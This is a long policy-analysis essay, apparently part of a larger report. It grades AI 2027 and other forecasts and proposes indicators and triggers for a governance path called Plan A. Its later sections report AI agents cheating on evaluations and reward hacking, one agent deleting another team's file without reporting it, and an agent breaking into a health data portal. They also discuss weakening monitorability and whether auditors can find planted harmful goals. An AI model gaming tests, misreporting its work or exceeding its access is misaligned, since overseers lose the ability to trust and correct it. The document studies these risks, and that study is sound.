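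The benchmark score is less certain than it looks because it depends on how many attempts a model gets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 62 to 65 percent with one attempt at each problem and about 70 percent when it could make several and submit the best. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an independent review, reports 80 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and 82 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, only three points short of the predicted 85 percent and a month late. If a forecast doesn't specify the number of attempts, the grader has to decide whether it failed badly or nearly came true.

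The grade for time horizons depends on the version of the prediction. AI's 80 percent time horizon on coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

The lowest grade, about 0.17, went to uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI software research. This low grade matters most, because the story's whole takeoff depends on that speed-up. But much of the shortfall arises because the authors have since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. When they wrote AI 2027, they had not seen an experiment by METR in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. Their estimate for the end of 2025 is now about what they had first assumed for the start of the year.

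Suppose a scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.2 to 1.4, but it actually rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The actual gain equals the predicted gain, but the multiplier is zero because the speed-up has only reached the scenario's starting value. The AI Futures Project calls its own grade for uplift arguably too harsh for this reason. That objection is fair if the grade is meant to measure how fast AI is improving, but a grade used to judge when AI will reach a given speed-up should reflect the lower starting point.

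The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. The mean across all 15 was 75 percent, and the median was 84 percent. Combining the predictions within each category first and then averaging the categories gave between 58 and 66 percent. If the seven computing predictions averaged 95 percent, for example, the other eight would have to average about 57 percent to produce an overall mean of 75.

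The authors prefer to average categories because they are mainly unsure how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and predictions about the amount don't address that. Averaging categories also makes statistical sense because seven measures of computing power, which rise and fall with the same investments and chip supply, provide much less evidence than seven unrelated predictions would. The result still depends on how the grader draws the categories. Separating revenue from valuation, for example, would give a different average.

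In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and found that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace, depending on which measures and averages it used. It settled on about 75 percent. This time it dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and it graded uplift inside AI companies separately from uplift with public models. Uplift was again far behind most other measures. The biggest miss was public salience, or how much the public has AI on its mind. Salience had not risen at all in the survey the project had chosen.

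A multiplier cannot capture some of the differences between the scenario and real events. The authors think the early-2026 chapter, on the automation of coding, was very accurate. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, compared with six in the story. But in the mid-2026 chapter, China merges its AI companies' research into one project, and as far as the authors know, this has not happened. The theft of Agent-2 and much of the later plot follow from that merger, so its apparent absence is a reason to doubt those chapters, rather than just expect their events later.

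### Stretching the rest of the story

In AI 2027, the takeoff from the full automation of coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after April 2025. Dividing a date's distance from April 2025 by the multiplier gives its adjusted distance. With a multiplier of 65 percent, the takeoff would run from about 32 to about 51 months after April 2025.

| Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length |
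|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2027 | December 2027 | 12 months |
| 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 months |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18 months |

This treats the multiplier as constant, which can mislead. In February 2026 the authors expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. Adjusting their model for this slowdown moved the takeoff at the 65 percent pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

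The calculation also lengthens the takeoff from 12 months to 18, although nothing that happened in 2025 measured how fast a takeoff would be. Takeoff speed depends on factors such as how much an automated researcher can achieve with limited chips, and a year of disappointing results on a coding test is very weak evidence about those factors.

A third problem is that a low multiplier may reflect a delay rather than a slower pace. Suppose events run exactly four months behind the story. At the end of 2025, nine months in, they have covered five months of the story, so the multiplier is 0.56. By August 2026, 16 months in, they have covered twelve, so the multiplier is 0.75. It has risen even though events have not sped up. The takeoff would begin in May 2027, but a projection using the 0.75 multiplier would put it in August 2027.

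The two published grades roughly fit this pattern. A multiplier of 0.65 after nine months means a delay of about three months, and one of 0.75 after 16 months means a delay of four. Taken literally, the grades imply that events covered about six months of the story in the seven months between gradings, a pace of almost 90 percent. Because the authors changed the list of predictions in between, this figure is only weak evidence that dates based on a constant 75 percent pace may be too late.

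### How the authors' own forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project uses the gradings as one of several sources of evidence. It mainly forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, which it defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's expected dates moved later during 2025, then moved earlier again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

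The project's old method extended the trend in time horizons. In August the project added two more. One extends the trend in AI company revenue. The other, which the team trusts most, extends the trend in how much AI speeds up coding. If *u* is the speed-up today, *U* the speed-up an automated coder would give and *d* the time *u* − 1 takes to double, the automated coder arrives after *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)). The formula subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help.

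Kokotajlo's medians were 2 for *u*, 20 for *U* and five months for *d*. With these values, the automated coder would arrive about 21 months after August 2026, in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. But a METR study had estimated the speed-up at only 1.04 to 1.2. With *u* at 1.2 and *d* still at five months, the date would be spring 2029. The date can therefore move by about a year because nobody knows how much AI helps programmers now.

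All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He moved his forecast one month earlier to account for the pace multiplier, since a 75 percent pace would bring an automated coder in mid-2027. This agreement is mild support at best, because the same few people chose the parameters for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

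The largest change came in November. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level that AI 2027 reaches five months later. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given only a 50 percent chance of one before 2029.

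The August figure, which put events at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, averages many indicators and measures progress since April 2025. The November figure, which put events five months ahead of the scenario, covers only the speed-up from AI. On that indicator, being five months ahead after 19 months is a multiplier of about 1.26. A closely related indicator had a multiplier of 0.17 in February.

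Much of that jump probably comes from better evidence. The February estimate had to rely on METR's experiment and company employees' self-reports, whereas METR could now examine a company's own records. The new estimate is still uncertain, as METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI would be speeding up progress by roughly a quarter, which the story depicts for early 2026, and reality would again be well behind the story's schedule. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

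Others also changed their forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's estimate. In it, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and calls for a pause, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many sceptics remain. An official who planned around Kokotajlo's forecast would have aimed for late 2029 at the start of the year and 2027 at the end, even though the second date is for a harder milestone. Such a planner should probably pay more attention to how much the forecast changes than to its latest date.

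### What other scorecards found

An independent tracker has followed 53 predictions from AI 2027 for about a year. In spring 2026 its author rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. The author counts the first three groups as successes, which make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51 percent. Leaving out the 22 without a clear verdict would raise this to 87 percent.

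In the tracker, most capabilities arrived later than in the story, while risks arrived earlier. In the story, Agent-2 becomes a dangerous hacker in early 2027. About a year before that date, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself. If this pattern holds, a government would be making a serious mistake if it slowed its cyber defence programme because AI is at "75 percent of the pace", since that average doesn't show that hacking, the indicator that matters most to the programme, is ahead of the story.

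*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a different forecast, the 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, and its failure weakens the essay's argument about geopolitics. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which helps prevent a grader from continually finding reasons to call a prediction "on track".

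Surveys allow a fairer comparison, because many people answer the same questions at the same time. At the end of 2024, the organisation behind AI Digest asked forecasters to predict AI's progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and fairly close on two others. It was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, partly because some forecasters had not extended the existing trend. The forecasters expected slightly too much on SWE-bench Verified, as AI 2027 did, and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

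*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) scores 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

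Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but even he predicted a score of only 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September. Forecasters had been about right on the same benchmark for 2025. Forecasting it a year further ahead was evidently much harder, so accurate forecasts for one year don't guarantee accurate forecasts for the next.

Todd's results make the grades for AI 2027 look better. Events moved at 75 percent of the pace the scenario depicted, so it was too fast, but most of the alternatives available in April 2025 were too slow, some by a much wider margin. A planner who dismissed AI 2027 as alarmist and followed the superforecasters would have been less prepared for 2026 than one who took the scenario literally.

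### Self-grading, vague claims and easy predictions

The AI Futures Project graded its own work, and several of its decisions happened to help its score. Dropping the mid-2025 benchmarks removed a clear miss. After the poor result on public salience, the group wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey, because AI seemed much more prominent to its members than a year earlier. A reader answered that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, so the survey deserves more trust than their impression. Another suggestion was to leave salience out, since AI does not improve faster when more people think about it. Leaving it out makes sense for forecasting dates, but the suggestion would have been more convincing before the result was known.

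Other decisions counted against the authors. They kept the low grade for uplift, though they thought it arguably unfair, and in February they reported the lower of two averages. They also published their figures in a spreadsheet, so critics can redo the calculation. The best remedy is still to settle the predictions, measures and weights before the period begins, and to have someone else do the grading.

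Vague wording gives a grader even more freedom. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to come true but specific ones are more useful. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to be as concrete as possible but did not always succeed. In the story, companies update their models "frequently", which can reasonably be read in two ways, so the prediction could hardly fail. The writers thought it had turned out about right. One reader, who had taken the word to mean daily or weekly retraining on the latest news, gave the prediction a B or B-minus. Kokotajlo replied that this kind of continual learning appears only in early 2027 of the story.

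The score also depends on how graders count partial successes. The State of AI Report (2026) graded ten of its predictions from the year before and found two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20 percent if only full hits count, 45 percent if partial hits count half, and 70 percent if they count fully.

Stated probabilities can reveal errors that a list of hits and misses would not. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, five with a chance of about 80 percent and five with a chance of about 20 percent. A well-calibrated forecaster would expect about four of the first group and one of the second to come true. If all ten did, the forecaster would have been too cautious, even though every prediction was a hit.

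Easy predictions inflate a score without showing foresight. AI 2027 acknowledges that its description of how companies train a model to follow a written list of principles was already true when it was published. Suppose half the predictions in a scenario are this easy and all come true, while only 40 percent of the difficult ones do. The scenario then scores 70 percent, although its author deserves a score of at most 40 percent.

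A harder test of a scenario is whether it correctly predicted something that a rival account did not. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose account diverges from AI 2027 mainly after strong AGI, also expected AI to improve on benchmarks and coding in 2025 and 2026. A high score for AI 2027 in those years therefore shows that its authors understood the trends, but only modestly supports their claim that a takeoff will follow. In February 2026 they expected that it would still be hard to tell at the end of the year whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research is more informative than benchmark scores because the two accounts imply different results for it.

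### When events leave the range

A set of exploratory scenarios has no single pace to compare events with, but events can still move faster than the scenarios describe. In Slow Burn, which depicts the lowest AI capability that the UK Government Office for Science considered plausible for 2030, skilled people are still better than AI at setting goals, negotiating and finding new ideas.

By November 2026, AI had passed part of this lower limit. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Three days later, three computer scientists posted a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which researchers had sought for decades. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in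 my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", while their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. At least in these fields, AI was already finding new ideas, work that Slow Burn still leaves mainly to people four years later.

Progress on long tasks has been just as fast. The UK report gives a time horizon of 12 hours for February 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Because the tasks changed, the doubling time of nearly eight months implied by these two figures is misleading. METR's own estimate is about 3.6 months, which would turn 27 hours into roughly 270 within a year.

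AI has not passed the lower limit in every area. Alpöge guided the approach to the proof, and choosing which problem to attack is part of setting goals. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better one achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. A mathematical proof is also not evidence that AI can negotiate.

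Even so, a department that uses Slow Burn as its cautious case is now preparing for AI that is in some respects weaker than what already exists. Open Frontier has the same capability score, so two of the five scenarios have this problem. Their other parts may still be useful, because investors could still panic and firms could still be slow to use AI, however capable it is. The office could keep those parts and raise the lowest level of capability, which would also give it the missing scenario, in which AI is very powerful but little used.

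## Measuring whether a chosen path is going well

The pace multiplier measures speed, but people who have chosen a path also need to know its direction. A sharp rise in benchmark scores could be followed by either the UK's Augmented Growth scenario, where people stay in charge of capable AI, or Take-Off, where the leading system conceals its goals. The scores might look the same in both for a while.

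The tax office has the same problem on a small scale. It can easily count the letters it answers, but that number rises whether the answers are right or wrong. To find out whether its plan is working, the office also has to count the wrong answers and check that it still has staff who can recognise them.

### From assumptions to triggers

Every path depends on assumptions that could fail, so planners can derive indicators of direction from the path itself. James Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes a method that he and his colleagues developed at RAND for the US Army. Planners first list what the plan takes for granted. They then pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan would have to change if they failed) and vulnerable (plausible events could make them fail during the plan's lifetime). For each of these, they look for a signpost, an early sign that the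 assumption is weakening. They also plan shaping actions to help keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

The tax office assumes that twelve clerks will be there to catch the AI's mistakes. This assumption is load-bearing and vulnerable, because the ministry has a reason to cut the clerks at every budget. A vacancy the ministry leaves unfilled would be a signpost. A law requiring the ministry to publish the error rate would be a shaping action, and training a few people in another department to step in would be a hedge.

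A signpost becomes a trigger when someone attaches a number and an action to it. The tax office already has a trigger, since it will return to full approval if more than 2 percent of checked replies are wrong. Whether this works depends on how many replies the clerks check. Suppose the true error rate is 1 percent, which the office accepts. If the clerks check 100 replies a month, chance alone will produce three or more errors in about 8 percent of months, so the office has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm a year. At that rate, it will soon ignore the trigger. With 1,000 checks a month, the yearly chance of a false alarm falls to about 2 percent.

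Someone must also be responsible for acting. If the head of the office decides each time whether 2.3 percent counts, she will be tempted to wait another month, especially if full approval would make the year's figures look worse. It is safer to restore full approval automatically and require her to publish her reasons for cancelling it.

The AI Futures Project has completed the first step for Plan A by publishing a list of the plan's assumptions. Finding signposts is harder. Larsen has none yet for whether AI models can be protected from theft, so the plan relies on its hedge of staying paused. The Foresight Institute's forecasting questions could serve as signposts for its two paths if someone specified what to do in response to each answer.

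### Leaving enough time to change course

Even an accurate trigger is useless if it comes too late. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) deals with timing, using a water management plan for the Dutch Rhine delta as its example. Each measure meets its goal only up to a certain point, such as a given rise in sea level. Planners map the measures and the points at which they could switch from one to another, and they prefer early measures that keep many later routes open.

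Suppose a city's flood barrier is good enough until the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes 20 years to plan and build. If the sea could rise by at most 1 centimetre a year, the city has to start work when the rise reaches 50 − 20 × 1 = 30 centimetres. If it could rise by 1.5 centimetres a year, the city has to start at 20 centimetres. If the city waited until the rise reached 50 centimetres, it would spend the next 20 years without proper protection. It should also keep developers off the only site where a larger barrier would fit, which costs little now and lets the city build there later.

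Many AI indicators grow exponentially, so their triggers have to be much further below the limit. The trigger becomes the limit divided by 2^(lead time / doubling time). Suppose a government wants new rules in force before public models reach a time horizon of 250 hours, and needs a year to pass them. At METR's estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year, so the trigger is a tenth of the limit, or 25 hours. Public models had reached that level by November 2026, so this government would already be late, even though the models had not yet reached 250 hours.

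Keeping routes open also helps decide the order of steps in Plan A. Domestic limits on AI research are a good first step because a government can later add a deal with China, a complete halt or a cap on chips. Starting with a hundredfold increase in computing power would be a poor choice, because a slow takeoff would be hard to get back if the deal failed.

### Six indicators for a path like Plan A

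The table applies this method to a path like Plan A, with readings from the second half of 2026. The triggers are illustrative, and a government would have to debate each number.

| What the path assumes | Indicator | Reading | Possible trigger | Who acts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can check each other | Inspection equipment that has passed a field trial | Core work is late or not yet started | No working prototype by the end of 2027 | Governments fund a crash programme |
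| Outsiders can see how companies build AI | Share of an evaluator's key evidence that it may publish | Less than half at Anthropic | Less than half in two reviews in a row | The legislature makes disclosure compulsory |
| AI models behave reliably | Share of test runs in which an agent cheats | 0.8% for the best model tested, 62.8% for the worst | More than 5% | The regulator allows only supervised use |
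| People can oversee AI models | Share of planted misbehaviour that monitors catch | No single figure, but many related properties are weakening | Less than 95% | Treaty members stop raising the capability limit |
| People who lose work still have an income | White-collar jobs compared with the earlier trend | 1.5 million too few in the US | 3 million too few | Congress starts payments |
| Neither side falls hopelessly behind in computing power | Capacity of China's largest AI data centre compared with the world's largest | About 7% for one of China's largest | The figure halves within a year | Negotiators revise the division of chips |

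The first reading comes from Friedman's summary of the AI Futures Project's own assessment. Counting prototypes shows whether the work is on schedule, but not whether the equipment will work when a government tries to cheat. A field trial should therefore include a team that tries to hide a training run from the inspectors.

The reading for the access indicator comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, and interviewed researchers. This was more access than it had expected, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The indicator measures the gap between what evaluators see and what they may publish, which matters for a treaty because other governments have to believe the result. But a company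 could raise its score by showing evaluators less, so someone also has to track how much they see.

The figures on cheating come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan. The company gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

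These tests can separate very good models from very bad ones, but not models with similar scores. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with an uncertainty range from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A regulator that acts at 5 percent would need many more runs to tell whether this model's true rate was above or below that threshold.

A low cheating rate among single agents may also be a poor guide to how large groups behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of the teammates who saw it also cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. If 256 agents each have an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one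 does is 87 percent, and the others may then copy it. Regulators should test agents in the same kinds of groups that companies will use.

Incidents outside the laboratory are a check on these tests. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Such cases prove that a type of failure can happen, but their number is hard to interpret because it rises both when people use more agents and when a company becomes more honest about incidents. If incidents double while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* also points out that many of the attacks by AI agents in 2026 involved models with their usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

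User reports are more plentiful but less reliable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 of them from public posts and labels them as reports, not verified events. An AI classifier rated 121 as severe and almost four-fifths as minor or negligible. The collection is useful for finding new kinds of failure, but people are much more likely to post when an agent deletes their files than when nothing goes wrong.

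The reading on oversight is the most worrying in the table. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could get worse. The institute then tracked the properties that make oversight possible while testing new models. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. This result is more convincing than a trend noticed afterwards because the institute had described its concerns first. It means people would be less likely to catch models with bad intentions, though it doesn't show that the models have any.

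Weaker oversight makes the figures on behaviour harder to trust. Suppose a company's agents misbehave in 4 percent of tasks and its monitors catch 90 percent of those cases, so it records misbehaviour in 3.6 percent of tasks. A year later the agents misbehave in 6 percent of tasks and the monitors catch only half of those cases, so it records 3 percent. The company would report an improvement even though misbehaviour had risen by half. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. A plan should therefore allow controls to be relaxed in response to a fall in recorded misbehaviour only if the monitors still catch as large a share of cases as before.

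The jobs figure is from a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). It combines a fall of about 700,000 in US white-collar employment since April 2023 with another 800,000 jobs that would exist if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the study names AI only as a possible cause.

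For Plan A, the number of jobs is also the wrong measure of success, because in the story large payments replace most people's wages. Congress can use the number of jobs to see that people will need those payments soon. To learn whether the path is going well, it would have to measure the incomes of people without work.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) compares Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites is a rough guide to how two countries compare, since a country with many medium-sized data centres would look weaker than it is. The comparison also doesn't show how power is spread within a country. To measure that, a government would need to know what share of the world's AI chips the largest owner controls.

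Shares can mislead too, because the total is growing so quickly that an inspector who always misses the same share lets more and more computing power go undeclared. According to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Under Plan A, inspectors are expected to miss about 1 percent of the world's chips. If the computing power of the whole stock grows at the same rate as sales, 1 percent of it in late 2029 will equal about 16 percent of today's total.

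### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's safety policy contains a trigger of this kind for AI research, with two conditions that Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, the company must observe or expect that AI capabilities are improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that AI doing research is the cause, rather than, for example, more computing power.

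In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in the private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

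METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had earlier reviewed the February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had done so. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not its observations of current models.

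Nearly four months passed between mid-July and that declaration, about as long as METR's time horizon takes to double. A better trigger would have accounted for uncertainty directly. For example, if the policy had required the company to act once there was a one-in-four chance that the acceleration exceeded 2, nobody would have needed to argue about whether 1.97 was below the threshold.

Including expectations in the threshold is sensible, for the same reason that the city starts its new barrier before the old one fails. But outsiders can hardly check what a company expects. A company can declare the threshold met without admitting that an evaluator was right about its current models, or delay the declaration by expecting slower progress. Requiring the company to publish a dated forecast each quarter would help others see whether its expectations were usually too low.

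The acceleration is also hard to measure. METR relied partly on a score that combines many benchmarks, which since October 2025 had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Brinsa reports that other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also drew on other evidence for its overall judgement of about two, which had a wide range. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarises the finding as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but omits the range and the fact that METR was measuring progress on well-specified tasks.

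A measured speedup depends on the baseline as much as on the current rate. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which can make the later increase look larger. For example, if a score rose by 10 points a year on average and by 13 in its fastest sustained period, a current rate of 20 is twice the average but only about 1.5 times the fastest. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest period as its baseline, while METR compared the current rate with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025.

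People also use "acceleration" for different quantities. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra shows how the company could still be progressing only twice as fast. She estimates that software research would have to go two to three times as fast to double the overall pace, because added computing power also drives progress. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas would run out sooner. A trigger set at "a tenfold speed-up" would therefore mean something very different for researchers' own work than for progress in the company's models.

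### When people or models game the measure

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Goodhart's law usually concerns officials or managers who work towards a target at the expense of its purpose, but AI models can also do this.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 leading models 23 cybersecurity tasks and had every attempt audited. The models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. An official who used the first figure would overestimate the models' ability to solve such tasks by about 60 percent. When Kouremetis forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33 to 8.5 percent, though four models cheated more. Each model attempted each task once under each set of instructions, so the results for individual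 models are less certain than the averages.

AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, expects that cheating may become a bigger problem if more capable models find new ways to do it. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of a test as well as its score, which takes time. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers get far less time with new models before release than they used to.

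Developers can also train a model to pass a test without making it more trustworthy in general. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private to prevent this. It pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so its independence depends on a written conflict-of-interest policy. Regulators could keep a second set of tasks that no developer has seen. A model that cheats in 1 percent of runs on the familiar tasks but 9 percent on the new ones has mostly learned not to cheat on the familiar ones.

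Some measures stop working as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August, so they could no longer measure how much better the next model was. A plan that relies on such a test needs a replacement ready before most models reach the top score.

### Who controls the evidence, and how late it arrives

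Most of the important evidence about AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers accelerate. This is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could worsen the race, but the redaction leaves the public relying on METR's word. Companies' review powers may also go unused. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

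One remedy is to give outsiders regular access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which can publish independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Since METR also assesses Anthropic, a mistake in its methods could affect the evidence about both companies. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the redacted evidence without giving it to competitors. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). That is a long wait for a first audit if AI keeps improving at its current rate.

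Evidence can also arrive too late to act on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed this in August 2026, four months after the gap ended. Any indicator that relied on the filters running was wrong for those eleven months.

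Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) describes another delay. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September. Someone who watches only public models will also see changes late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when you count its unreleased models.

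New laws set deadlines for reporting some of this evidence. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and that New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. These duties are more useful than voluntary lists because they apply to companies that would rather stay silent. However, a company still has to notice the incident and decide that it is critical. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any developer the law covers, so the penalty alone may not persuade a company to report something embarrassing.

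### Claims about alignment that nobody can grade yet

Plan A ultimately depends on whether AI models have the goals their developers intended, and no indicator in the table measures that directly. A model that has those goals, one that lacks the ability to behave otherwise, and one that recognises when it is being tested can all produce the same low rate of cheating.

Showing that a model rarely fails takes a very large number of tests. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, the usual rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 300 clean tests, the rate could still be 1 percent. To show that it is below one in 100,000, evaluators would need 300,000 clean tests, and the result would hold only if the model behaved the same way outside the tests. In Plan A, people eventually let AIs decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and nobody can test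 that situation realistically.

Researchers can measure some evidence of whether a path is going well, such as how reliably auditors detect harmful goals in a model. To test this, one team can secretly train a harmful goal into a model and see whether another team finds it. If auditors find only six of ten planted goals, they shouldn't clear a real model just because they found nothing in it. But finding all ten would not prove that they could detect a goal that arose by accident in a much more capable model.

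A progress report on a path like Plan A should therefore mark alignment as "unknown" until someone has a test that could show it is failing. Officials will be tempted to write "on track" when nothing has gone wrong, and after several such reports they may treat the matter as settled. While alignment is marked "unknown", the capability limit should stay in place, even if every other indicator looks good and the delay is losing companies money.
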